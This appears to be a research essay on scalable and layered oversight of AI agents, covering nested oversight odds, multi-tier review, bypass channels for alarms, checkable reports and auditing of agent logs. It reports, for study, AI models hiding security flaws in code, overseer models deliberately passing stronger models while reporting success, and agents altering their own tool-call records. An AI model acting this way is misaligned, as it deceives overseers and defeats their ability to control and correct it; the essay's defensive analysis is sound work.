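[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n.

The table applies this formula to a difference of 400 points.

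| Guard's lead over an equally able Houdini | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

Engels and colleagues prove that if Guards have no lead, a single step is best for any difference in ability, because extra steps only add chances to fail. If Guards have a large lead, two steps are best for a difference of 400 points, but the improvement over one step is modest.

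Extra steps help more when the difference in ability (D) is larger. With a difference of 800 points and a Guard lead of 400 at equal ability, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 33% with four. When Guards have an overwhelming lead, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about nine for a difference of 1,500 points. Whether to add tiers therefore depends more on whether overseers have the advantage at equal ability than on how many tiers an organisation can afford.

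### How often the chain would work

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of the four games and calculated the best number of steps for each. The version of their paper stored in October 2025 gives these estimates for a difference of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
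| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the Debate figure is weak, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the difference grows.

These numbers rely on a long extrapolation. The strongest of the study's 14 models, a version of GPT-4o, scored 1377 in Chatbot Arena, and the weakest, the small Llama 3.2 3B, scored 1103. That is a gap of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that skill would keep changing at the same rate. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and testing the much stronger models released since then could show whether those lines still hold.

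The results also depend on the choice of game and data. The Debate estimate uses questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Two other sets of questions showed similar trends, but on a third, better models were hardly better judges. In Wargames, the models only describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out. They attacked only because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that mistakes at different steps may be related. If they are, multiplying the separate chances could give a result that is too high or too low.

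The games also measure only part of what would have to go right at each step of the chain. A Guard that finds a backdoor stops one attack, but that does not make the model that wrote the backdoor a trustworthy overseer, and the calculation treats each win as if it did. A real chain could therefore do worse than the estimates even if every line were correct.

The standards for other dangerous technologies are far higher. Engels and colleagues cite US targets of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. For a chain of five steps to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 50,000, and the failure rates in all four games were far higher than that.

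The process has to be more reliable if an organisation must repeat all of it for every new model and any failure means permanent loss of control, because the chance of staying in control shrinks with each repetition. With a 1% risk of failure each time, that chance falls below one half after 69 repetitions. At the failure rate estimated for Debate, it falls below one half after two.

### More reviewers on a case, or more links in a chain

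Extra tiers of AI overseers can make oversight more or less reliable, depending on how they are arranged. Suppose each overseer does its job correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If three overseers look for the same danger and any one of them can raise the alarm, they miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they form a chain in which each must succeed before the next can be trusted, the chain fails in 27% of cases. An organisation that announces "three tiers of AI oversight" could mean either arrangement.

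In Kim and colleagues' system, agents within a tier back each other up, since one flag is enough. The tiers themselves work like a chain, because the next tier must accept a flag. The final agent sees all the opinions, which reduces the damage when a tier wrongly refuses a case.

Later studies have tested related systems but have not repeated either experiment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with several ways of organising a group. When an orchestrator checked its subagents' work before combining it, the rate of factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where figures are easier to verify. When agents worked separately without checks, the error rate rose by 4.6%. One layer of checking helped but left more than three quarters of the errors. The study provides little evidence about a second layer, which would have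 to catch the errors that were hardest for the first to detect.

Extra checks can also make a system perform worse. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a system for office tasks that matches the amount of checking to each task's estimated risk, and can add checks midway if a task turns out riskier than expected. More than 54% of tasks received only light checks, and 14.9% received the full set. When every task received full checks, costs rose by 139% and the success rate fell by 3.7%.

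In the same study, removing the critic, an agent that looks for actions such as unsafe bulk changes, raised one of the system's error rates from 0.5% to 6.3%. The verifier, which tests whether a task is really finished, was similarly useful, because 15.1% of the tasks that agents marked as complete were unfinished. These results, which come from the system's own developers, suggest that giving each overseer something specific to check is more useful than adding levels of general review for every task.

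Much of the error correction in multi-agent systems happens without an overseer. *MASIF* (2026) traced how systems handled errors that arose during runs. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. Other agents also made repairs, but recovery within a single agent was more common. An extra tier therefore adds less than a count of subagents' errors would suggest, since subagents would have dealt with some of those errors anyway.

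None of this tests what happens when a leader controls the report. In Kim and colleagues' system, reviewers in every tier read the original case, and their opinions reach the final agent without being replaced by a summary. Nobody can reword, omit or delay a colleague's finding. The tiers also don't reduce the final agent's reading, which is at most six opinions. In the company with 729 reviewers, leaders have to shorten the material, a step Kim and colleagues did not test.

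Engels and colleagues' chain has no reports in this sense, because the calculation treats each Guard's win or loss as known. In practice, people would have to rely on the Guard, or on a later model in the chain, to tell them whether oversight had succeeded. Every Guard in the study also played to win. A Guard that deliberately let the stronger model through could report success, and the next step would then begin with an overseer that nobody had properly checked.

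## How can the top tier hear from people or agents below the leader?

The top tier can let subordinates report without going through the leader, give the same case to more than one group, or use a decision rule that counts every overseer's judgement directly. A second reporting route helps most when it fails for different reasons than the leader does. These designs give the top tier more to read and can make human leaders reluctant to hire able subordinates.

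### Four remedies from Downs

Four remedies for distorted reports go back to Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The top tier can get the same facts from several sources, correct for a known bias, use fewer intermediaries or bypass them, and use messages that are hard to alter.

The top tier can compare accounts if it has several sources. In his 1964 paper, Downs wrote that redundant channels look inefficient, but that top officials need them to check how much the official channels distort information. The comparison fails if the sources all rely on the same original record. If an agent deleted a log file but the entry reads only "log file missing", two leaders who work from that entry will agree, and neither will mention the deletion. Downs also noted that organisations prefer to recruit people with similar goals, because this makes them easier and cheaper to run. Recruiting this way also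 makes members more likely to leave out the same things.

The committee corrects for a known bias by adding back what a leader usually takes off. This goes wrong if the committee misjudges who is biased. Suppose three of nine leaders lower their risk scores by nine points and the other six are honest, so the average is three points too low. If the committee adds nine points to every score, the average will be six points too high. A leader who expects the correction can also lower the score further, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Adjusting scores also can't recover a finding that never reached the committee.

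With fewer intermediaries, a finding has fewer chances to get lost, but the committee and each remaining leader have more to read. A bypass channel keeps the leaders and lets only some messages go around them.

A message that is hard to alter, such as a count or a code from a fixed list, leaves a leader little to reword. The leader can still withhold it or influence what the reviewer writes.

### What a second channel is worth

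Suppose a leader suppresses half of all real alarms, and a second route to the committee also loses half. If the two fail independently, the committee misses 25% of real alarms instead of 50%. If they always fail on the same alarms, it still misses 50%.

Most cases lie in between. If each route loses a share s of the alarms and r is the correlation between their failures, the share that both lose is

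s² + r × s × (1 − s).

| Each route loses | Both lose, if independent | Both lose, if the correlation is 0.5 | Both lose, if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

Correlation matters more when the routes are reliable. Two independent routes that each lose 1% of alarms would together lose one in 10,000, but with a correlation of 0.5 they lose about 50 times as many. Losses can be correlated because both routes use the same AI model or reporting form, or because both leaders want to please the same manager. Opposed interests can make the correlation negative. If a department that uses an AI agent suppresses exactly the alarms that its critics are keen to send, the joint loss can fall below 25%.

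The committee can estimate how many alarms it is missing by comparing those that arrive by two routes, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose there were 100 real alarms. Each route delivers 50, and 25 alarms arrive by both. Half of the second route's alarms also came by the first, so the first route probably delivers about half of all alarms, which puts the total at about 100. The committee has seen 75 different alarms, so it can infer that about 25 are missing. But if both routes deliver the same 50 alarms, the committee would estimate that none are missing when half of them are. Close agreement between the routes is therefore reassuring only if the committee has some other reason to think they are independent.

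Opening a second channel may also change what the top tier hears through the first. McGee and Yang (2011) model two senders who each know something different and report to the same receiver. When each sender's bias is constant, one sender revealing more leads the other to do the same, but when the bias varies with what the sender knows, it can lead the other to reveal less.

### Five ways round a leader

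The most direct way to bypass the leader is an alarm that any member can send straight to the top tier, like the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires. The leader cannot stop the alarm, but the member has to be willing to send it. A subagent has no career to protect, but it can send an alarm only if its designers have given it a channel that the orchestrator cannot switch off.

These alarms can easily overload the committee. Suppose that in one month, one of 729 reviewers finds something dangerous, and each of the others has a 1% chance of sending a false alarm. The committee would receive about seven false alarms along with the real one, or about 73 if the chance were 10%. Downs predicted that requests for a free service always rise until they exhaust the provider's capacity, and that the provider then discourages them with delays and long forms. Such obstacles would deter real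 alarms too. The committee could instead hire staff to sort the alarms, but those staff would be leaders in the sense used here and could filter what they pass on.

A minority report takes up less of the committee's attention, because it arrives with the group's verdict. When eight reviewers find nothing and the ninth reports that an agent deleted a log file, the leader sends the majority's conclusion and attaches the ninth reviewer's statement. The leader has to pass the statement on word for word, because disagreement tended to disappear in Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiment. The number of statements is again the limit. The committee would receive 81 of them along with its nine reports if every one of the 81 groups had one dissenter, and about four if one group in 20 did. Dissenters also have to disagree openly with their colleagues, which some will avoid.

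In a skip-level meeting, a senior person talks to a leader's subordinates without the leader. The senior person starts the conversation, so nobody has to decide to raise an alarm, but a particular problem is unlikely to come up in any one meeting. If the committee meets one randomly chosen member of each group of nine, it has a one in nine chance of meeting the reviewer who found the deletion. It is much more likely to hear about the deletion if that reviewer told the whole group, because any of the nine could then mention it. So skip-level meetings are better for learning what a group knows and its leader has played down than for finding something that only one person noticed.

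Two groups can also work on the same case without seeing each other's reports. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, asks whether such duplication in government is waste or a hedge against political uncertainty. In oversight, it halves the number of cases the same reviewers can cover. The committee also has to settle disagreements, which will arise in almost one case in ten if each group is right 95% of the time and they err independently.

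The last design is to rotate the leaders. Suppose one member in each group of nine would suppress any alarm. Permanent leaders chosen at random would leave about one group in nine blocked all the time, while monthly rotation would block every group one month in nine. The average loss is the same, so rotation doesn't make a one-time finding more likely to get through. But if an agent keeps deleting files, the next month's leader can report it. A drawback is that new leaders have less experience in telling real alarms from false ones. Rotation doesn't help if all the members want the same decision, or if the new leader is another copy of the same model with the same instructions.

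### Why a leader might hire weaker people

Letting subordinates report past their manager can also change whom the manager hires. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, argue that forbidding this can give managers a reason to recruit the best subordinates they can find, because those subordinates then can't easily take the managers' jobs.

Their 2001 working paper of the same title describes the model. An employer learns about a manager from the unit's results, and sometimes from a subordinate who can prove that she is better than the manager. The employer replaces the manager if the results are poor or the subordinate provides this proof. An able subordinate therefore helps the manager by improving the results, but also threatens the manager's job.

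Suppose a poor manager's unit succeeds 60% of the time with an able subordinate and 40% of the time with a weak one. If subordinates cannot reach the employer, those are also the manager's chances of keeping the job. If half of the able subordinate's messages get through, the manager's chance with her falls to 30%, and the weak subordinate becomes the safer choice. The two choices are equally safe when one message in three gets through.

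Friebel and Raith find that the best policy may be to forbid messages that bypass managers, to let some through, or to allow them all. A firm has more reason to restrict them when it cannot easily monitor managers' hiring decisions, and when managers must work harder to find good people. They cite as evidence management writers who warn that bypassed managers become resentful and suspicious, and a 1997 survey in which only 9% of 305 firms had subordinates appraise their superiors. This evidence is consistent with the theory, but the firms may have had other reasons for not using such appraisals.

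The messages in the model are about who is better at the job. An alarm about an AI agent's conduct should threaten a leader less, unless it also reveals that the leader ignored an earlier warning. A company could therefore limit its bypass channel to findings about the agents. It could also guarantee managers' jobs, as universities do, or promote able subordinates into other units. Friebel and Raith discuss both options, which have drawbacks, and suggest that restricting communication may be more efficient. The argument depends on the leader wanting to keep the position, so it applies to an AI orchestrator only if training has given it a similar aim.

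### Giving more than one agent the power to prevent harm

A bypass channel carries information past a leader but doesn't change the leader's share in the decision. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) consider how to divide the decisions. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed that no harm would occur, whatever the others did. A process has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

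In the paper's example, six factories take turns dumping waste. Each can choose between two of three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if all four factories that can reach it dump there. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can save the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other can add at most two loads to any lake and the fish survive three. If fish die, both agents could have prevented it, so the process has 2-oversight.

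The main result is that if any division of control gives k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too. Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that checks whether such a division exists and, if so, constructs it. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the process, so it remains practical for fairly large ones. They write that 2-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and that protecting against k rogue agents acting together requires (k + 1)-oversight.

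Under this definition, being able to raise an alarm may not make a reviewer responsible for harm. Suppose two reviewers decide in turn whether an AI agent may continue, and either can stop it. If the agent later causes harm, both are responsible. Now suppose the first reviewer can only send an alarm to a leader, who decides whether to stop the agent. Only the leader is then responsible, because the reviewer could not have guaranteed that the harm would be prevented. The same is true if the alarm goes straight to the committee but the committee can ignore it. The reviewer becomes responsible only if the alarm itself stops the agent, but false alarms are then much more disruptive because they stop the agent too.

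Mohsen and Naumov proved their result mathematically and ran no experiments. It gives the number of agents that could have prevented harm, but not how likely they were to do so. Two copies of one model count as two agents even if both would miss the same danger. In the theory, every agent knows all the earlier decisions. An agent that learns of them from a leader's report may be able to prevent harm but not know that it needs to.

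The theory does not cover simultaneous votes. If three reviewers all vote at the same time to let an agent continue and the majority decides, none of them could have changed the result alone, so nobody is responsible under the definition. A committee of committees would therefore benefit most from designs in which reviewers decide one after another.

### Adding up every overseer's score

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* takes the leader out of the calculation. In this paper, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, in which an AI agent suggests several actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One of the options is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every option, and a fixed rule combines the scores:

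1. For each overseer, take the difference between the score for an action and the score for the baseline, ignoring which is higher.
2. Add up these differences.
3. Multiply the total by a caution weight, and subtract the result from the action's usefulness.
4. Choose the action with the highest remaining score.

Suppose three overseers score the baseline 9, 9 and 8 for safety and a proposed action 8, 9 and 2. The scores differ by 1, 0 and 6, and the system multiplies the total, 7, by a caution weight to get a penalty. If the agent rates the action three points more useful than the baseline, the system chooses it at a weight of 0.2 (a penalty of 1.4) and rejects it at 0.5 (a penalty of 3.5). One worried overseer can thus change the decision without persuading the others or a leader.

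The system adjusts the caution weight as it learns whether its actions did harm. The operator sets a target, such as harm in no more than 5% of actions. At that target, with the main experiment's settings, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline is always harmless, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline, and that the system finds out after each action whether that action did harm.

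The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough solution. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. The quick solution was the baseline. Ten overseers, all separate calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each read the solution and four randomly chosen files from the project.

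The last column of the table is a comparison that is not in the paper. It shows how many problems choosing at random between the quick and the thorough solution would solve, without consulting any overseer, if it let through the same share of flawed solutions.

| Target for flawed solutions | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved | Solved by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always the baseline) | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
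| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| None (no oversight) | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, mostly because it learned afterwards which solutions were flawed. The overseers contributed little, and the system solved only about one to four more of the 300 problems than the lottery would have. A repetition with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models also suggests that the overseers mattered little. For a target of 10%, the rate was 12.2% with one overseer and 9.7% with ten.

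Overseers seem to have helped more in a text-based game with moral choices, where each of the five judged a different question, such as honesty or harm. With a target of 15%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as many points as it did without oversight (55.5 and 54.0). With a similar lottery, it would have earned roughly 46. But each setting had only ten runs, and the points varied a lot between runs.

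Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a majority vote whose threshold for approval adapted to past results. The two did about equally well while conditions stayed the same. When the share of problems with secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80%, the vote let through 18.2% flawed solutions against a target of 5%, and their method let through 6.1%. The vote adjusted its threshold more slowly, so the comparison does not show that adding up scores is better than counting votes.

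The rule ignores the direction of a difference, so an overseer who thinks an action is much safer than the baseline adds as much to the penalty as one who thinks it is much more dangerous. In a large group, small random differences can also outweigh a single warning. If 728 reviewers each differ from their baseline score by half a point for no particular reason, they add 364 points to the penalty, while one alarmed reviewer adds at most nine on a scale from 1 to 10.

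Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it limits a long-run rate and becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. They also note that reliable information about outcomes is often scarce. Whoever records the outcomes therefore gains much of the power that the method takes from leaders. If that person or AI system leaves out half the harmful actions, the method will hold the recorded rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%.

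## How can a leader's report be made checkable?

The top tier can keep its leaders if it can test their reports. For this to work, leaders have to make claims that someone could prove wrong, and the top tier has to compare some of them with raw records the leaders don't control. Downs favoured messages that are hard to alter, such as counts and fixed codes, but a leader can still send a false count.

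### Reports that inform and reports that seek approval

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes two uses of language when one party delegates work to another. Cybernetic language, in the paper's narrow sense of the word, is meant to bring something about. For example, "pass the salt" succeeds if the listener passes the salt. Epistemic language is meant to convey what is the case, and it succeeds if it is accurate and the listener can check that it is. The wording alone may not show which use is intended. The paper's example is "You look good today", which may be an honest observation or flattery. Both uses are legitimate, but the danger for oversight is a report that sounds like an explanation when its only purpose is to get approval.

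Suppose an AI agent has to combine two conflicting versions of a program and reports that it kept the newer one. The report could be true, or it could be a way to avoid questions. It becomes testable if the agent adds that the older version still relied on a part of the system that no longer exists. A reader can check that claim, and if it is false, the agent's stated reason for its choice fails.

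Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with a condition that would have changed it, stated so that a third party can test it. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been the same whatever the content, so a leader who only rubber-stamps has no such condition to give. A dishonest leader can invent one, but stating it gives a third party something to test, and the test may show that it is false.

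Lumbroso illustrates the idea with three pieces of work he delegated to AI systems: a navigation strip for lecture slides, a mobile app, and the initial design of a software project. For the app, the AI systems gave a reason for each choice and sent screenshots. He could check whether the app did what he wanted, but he did not know the programming language, so he could only read and question the reasons for technical choices. He calls these episodes illustrations, not controlled evidence. He did not compare the method with ordinary instructions, and he accepts that a skilled person with a capable model might have done as well without it.

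Two experiments that he cites are better evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A longer explanation from a leader may therefore only make a committee more trusting, unless it comes with a source the committee can check.

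### Rewriting a poor report

The committee can test almost nothing in a report that reads "Nine cases reviewed, no serious concerns." The table shows how the leader of a group of nine reviewers could report the same week's work, including the deleted log file described in earlier sections.

| Field | What the leader writes | Distortion it exposes | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and dates | Cases 201 to 209, all reviewed. Last finding 6 March, report signed 8 March. | Missing cases and delay | Events that never became a case |
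| Votes | Continue: 8. Stop: 1. | A split vote presented as agreement | Pressure on members before they voted |
| Dissent, word for word | "The agent deleted a log file. Nobody had told it to." | Softened wording | Objections that a reviewer never wrote down |
| Confidence that the agent is safe to run | Eight reviewers: 90% or more. One reviewer: 20%. | Doubt that a firm verdict conceals | Whether the reviewers' confidence is justified |
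| Left out | Four late log entries, two formatting errors. | Omissions that the list does not cover | A serious finding that the leader describes as minor |
| Raw records | Links to the nine findings, the server's activity log and the backup index, with the name of whoever keeps each one. | Differences between the findings and the report | Events that no record captured |
| What would change the verdict | If the backup copy, due on 12 March, shows that the file held customer data, we would vote to stop. | A verdict that no evidence could change | Reasons that the leader does not mention |

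The last field works only if someone can test the condition. If the deleted file has no backup, the leader can promise to reconsider depending on what it contained and never have to do so.

Even people who want to fill in this field properly may fail. Lumbroso has a similar form with five parts: options, recommendation, rationale, confidence and "falsifier", the condition that would reverse the choice. When he audited ten falsifiers written in real use, all ten described the consequences of being wrong instead. In a leader's report, the equivalent would be "if we are wrong, we lose two days of work", which gives the committee nothing to look for. He warns that a form becomes "a stamp with more boxes" if nobody checks the fields.

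Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the form also needs a space for work the group could not do. Some fields become harder to use at the next tier. A leader who receives nine such reports can add up the votes exactly and keep all the links, but has to shorten nine lists of omissions and perhaps nine dissents. This shortening is a second round of filtering, and the committee's main protection against it is the links to the original findings.

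If the leader is an AI system, its operator can test the last field by running the system again. In a test Lumbroso proposes, a second reader sees only the report and predicts whether the verdict would change if a particular fact were different. The operator then gives the same model the original material twice, once unchanged and once with that fact altered, and compares the verdicts.

In the example, the altered material might include a backup copy full of customer data. If the leader still votes to continue, the condition it gave may not have affected its decision. The operator should also change something irrelevant, such as the name of the deleted file. If that changes the verdict, the leader may have relied on a reason it didn't report, or its answers may be unstable. A correct prediction shows that the report describes how the leader decides, but it doesn't show that the decision was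 right. Lumbroso has not yet run the test.

### Records that the leader does not write

Links to raw records help only if the records are complete, and the agent under review often writes them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines what it takes to check a claim such as "a person approves every external email". Someone must first specify which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and how the records will determine the result. The claim can then be judged "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

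In an invented case, an agent's emails leave records in three places: the agent's own log, a server that stores approvals, and the gateway that delivers all outgoing mail. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete list of approvals has none for that email, which contradicts the claim that every email was approved. For another, the server's list for that hour was lost, so the auditor should call the case undecidable and name the missing record. The gateway also delivered four emails with attachments, but the agent's log lists only three, even though every signature in the log is valid.

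One proven violation refutes a leader's claim of "no serious concerns", but confirming the claim requires a record that would have captured any violation and was written by neither the agent nor the leader. Zhao proves that no sound method can declare such a claim supported if an extra violation could have happened without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

Making a log harder to alter does not solve this. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes visible. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log caught none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had inserted, while a log kept outside the system caught all 28. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from METR's investigation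 of the Hugging Face break-in, which found agents altering the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

An outside log has gaps too. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes several ways to attach a recorder to an agent and notes that, with each one, the recorder captures only the calls that reach it.

A committee can at least make missing findings visible by listing the expected ones in advance. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, tried this with 30 simulated sales negotiations between AI agents. They signed the list of negotiations before any began and required a final record for each. When they withheld one record, their checking program reported that it could not confirm the set was complete. The records added 0.021% to the models' running time and about 10 kilobytes per negotiation, but one operator controlled every role in the prototype. If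 the committee numbers all 729 cases before the reviewers start, a leader cannot drop one without leaving a gap. However, a list of expected records cannot reveal an event that somebody kept away from the recorder.

### Reading a sample

The committee does not have to read every finding to catch a leader who regularly suppresses them. Suppose a leader has suppressed 5 of 100 findings, and the committee reads 20 of the raw findings at random. The probability that it misses all five is

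(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 31.9%,

so it meets at least one suppressed finding 68.1% of the time.

| Findings suppressed out of 100 | Committee reads 10 | Committee reads 20 | Committee reads 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 36.2% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 68.1% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 90.5% | 99.9% |

Sampling is a good way to check whether a leader habitually suppresses findings, but a poor way to find one rare danger. If the leader suppresses 5% of findings, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one suppressed finding, even if there are millions to choose from. If the deleted log file is the only one of the company's 729 findings that was suppressed, a sample of 20 has a 2.7% chance of including it.

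The committee also has to recognise a suppressed finding when it reads one. Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula for repeated inspections that allows for this. If an auditor checks m of n items in each round and recognises a fault with probability d, the chance of catching a particular recurring fault within c rounds is

1 − (1 − d × m/n)^c.

Suppose a leader suppresses one finding out of 100 every month. If the committee reads 20 of the 100 each month and recognises 80% of the suppressed findings it reads, it has a 16% chance of catching the leader in any one month and an 88% chance over a year.

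A field listing what the leader left out makes suspicious omissions easier to recognize. Leaders have to omit things, so a finding's absence from the summary proves little by itself. If the finding is also missing from the list of omissions, the leader should explain why. The committee should choose which findings to check only after the report arrives, because a leader who knows the sample in advance can report only those findings honestly. It should also keep the reports from every tier so that, if a finding disappears, it can tell which leader removed it.

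### How large a penalty, and for whom?

The risk of detection deters a leader who weighs gains against losses if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from suppressing.

With a 68.1% chance of detection, the penalty has to be about 1.5 times the gain to deter the leader. If the leader can get the same gain by hiding one decisive finding out of 100, the chance of detection falls to 20% and the penalty has to be five times the gain. For one finding out of 729, the penalty has to be about 36 times the gain. A given penalty therefore deters least when a single finding would decide the matter.

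Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same condition to companies deciding whether to obey India's data protection law, counting damage to a company's reputation as well as the fine. In their example, the fine is so large that a 3% chance that a breach leads to a penalty is enough to make compliance worthwhile. They conclude that better detection matters more than higher fines.

Large penalties also frighten honest leaders, a problem that Tirole's payment for disclosure avoids. A leader who could lose their job over any omission will pass on everything, and the committee will again have too much to read. It would be safer to punish only serious omissions that the leader did not declare.

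All this assumes a leader who minds losing money, status or a job. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay cannot influence it. In their view, agents depart from what people want because instructions are incomplete, agents act on information that people never saw, and people see the results but not the steps. That leaves monitoring and built-in limits as ways to control agents. This argument may be too simple, since developers can change a model's behaviour by penalising it in training. But if they penalise only the omissions that sampling catches, the model could learn to make omissions that sampling misses.

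Another option is to penalise the company that supplies the agent. Hua and colleagues propose a scheme in which the provider promises that its agent will follow certain rules, such as emailing only people on a list, and deposits money to back the promise. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the agent's records. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit. The provider also loses the claim if it doesn't produce the records within three days or if they don't match digital fingerprints stored earlier, so it gains nothing by withholding incriminating records.

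In tests on three benchmarks, the checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant details in a structured form, these rates rose to 79.8% and 7.4%. If one run in 100 broke a promise and users challenged every run, only about one in 11 rulings against the provider would be correct with the original software. The bond, which goes to the provider if a claim fails, discourages indiscriminate challenges.

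The scheme covers only rules that a program can check from the records, and it assumes the provider has installed the recording software properly. It could penalise a leader for sending a report late or leaving out a numbered case, but not for calling a serious finding minor.

### Checks along a chain of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent should keep dividing the task until each part matches an available test. They call this contract-first decomposition. The question "Is this agent safe?" would fail the rule, while "Did it delete any file without an instruction?" would pass if the records are complete. Many such answers may still not settle the larger question, so a leader or committee will still have to use some judgement.

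They list several ways to verify a result. The agent that delegated the task can inspect the result, a trusted third party can audit it, or a cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly without revealing private data. Several agents can also check the result, with a reward for those who agree with the majority. This last method seems badly suited to oversight, because it would reward the one reviewer who noticed the deletion for agreeing with the other eight.

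*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gives a concrete example from computer networks. A "completion contract" lists every observation that a task requires, with its source, the exact query and a rule for how recent the answer must be. To confirm that two devices are connected, the system needs an observation from each of them. If evidence is missing, the system by default refuses a claim of completion. A committee could likewise treat any case without a linked finding as open, whatever the leader claims in the summary.

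Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. B has to verify C's work and send C's signed statement to A along with its own. A then checks B's work and that B verified C's. B answers to A for the whole task, even if C causes a failure. Because A receives C's signed statement, B cannot reword it unnoticed. But a signature proves only who made a statement, and B and C can both sign something false.

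One proposal for long chains is to add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. An AI leader's acceptance of liability means little unless a person or company is answerable for it.

They also limit what each agent may do. An agent that delegates part of a task can grant only the access that part requires, never all of its own permissions. This limits the harm a false report can do, though it doesn't make the report more accurate. For example, a leader with read-only access to the reviewers' findings can misdescribe them but cannot delete them. Similarly, a leader who may extend an agent's run by one day cannot let a subagent extend it by a month.

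The framework also includes a penalty. An agent puts down a deposit before it starts, and its result stands unless whoever delegated the task challenges it within a set period. A suppressed finding may surface long after that period ends, as the Medicare breach did. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the agent's reputation score, so it could lose future work and permissions.

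### Someone still has to do the checking

Software can easily do some of the checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which each claim must cite a specific place in the records. The system retrieves the passage, runs an automatic check where one exists, and rejects the claim if the check fails. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate checker. Similarly, a program could confirm that a leader's links work, the votes add up to nine, and no case number is missing.

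A reader has to judge whether a deletion was serious. In the company with 729 reviewers, each of the nine leaders who report to the committee covers 81 findings. If a leader has hidden four of them, the committee must read 20 of the 81 to have about a 69% chance of seeing at least one hidden finding. For all nine leaders, that means reading 180 findings in addition to the nine reports. If the committee reads only two findings per leader, the chance falls to about 10%.

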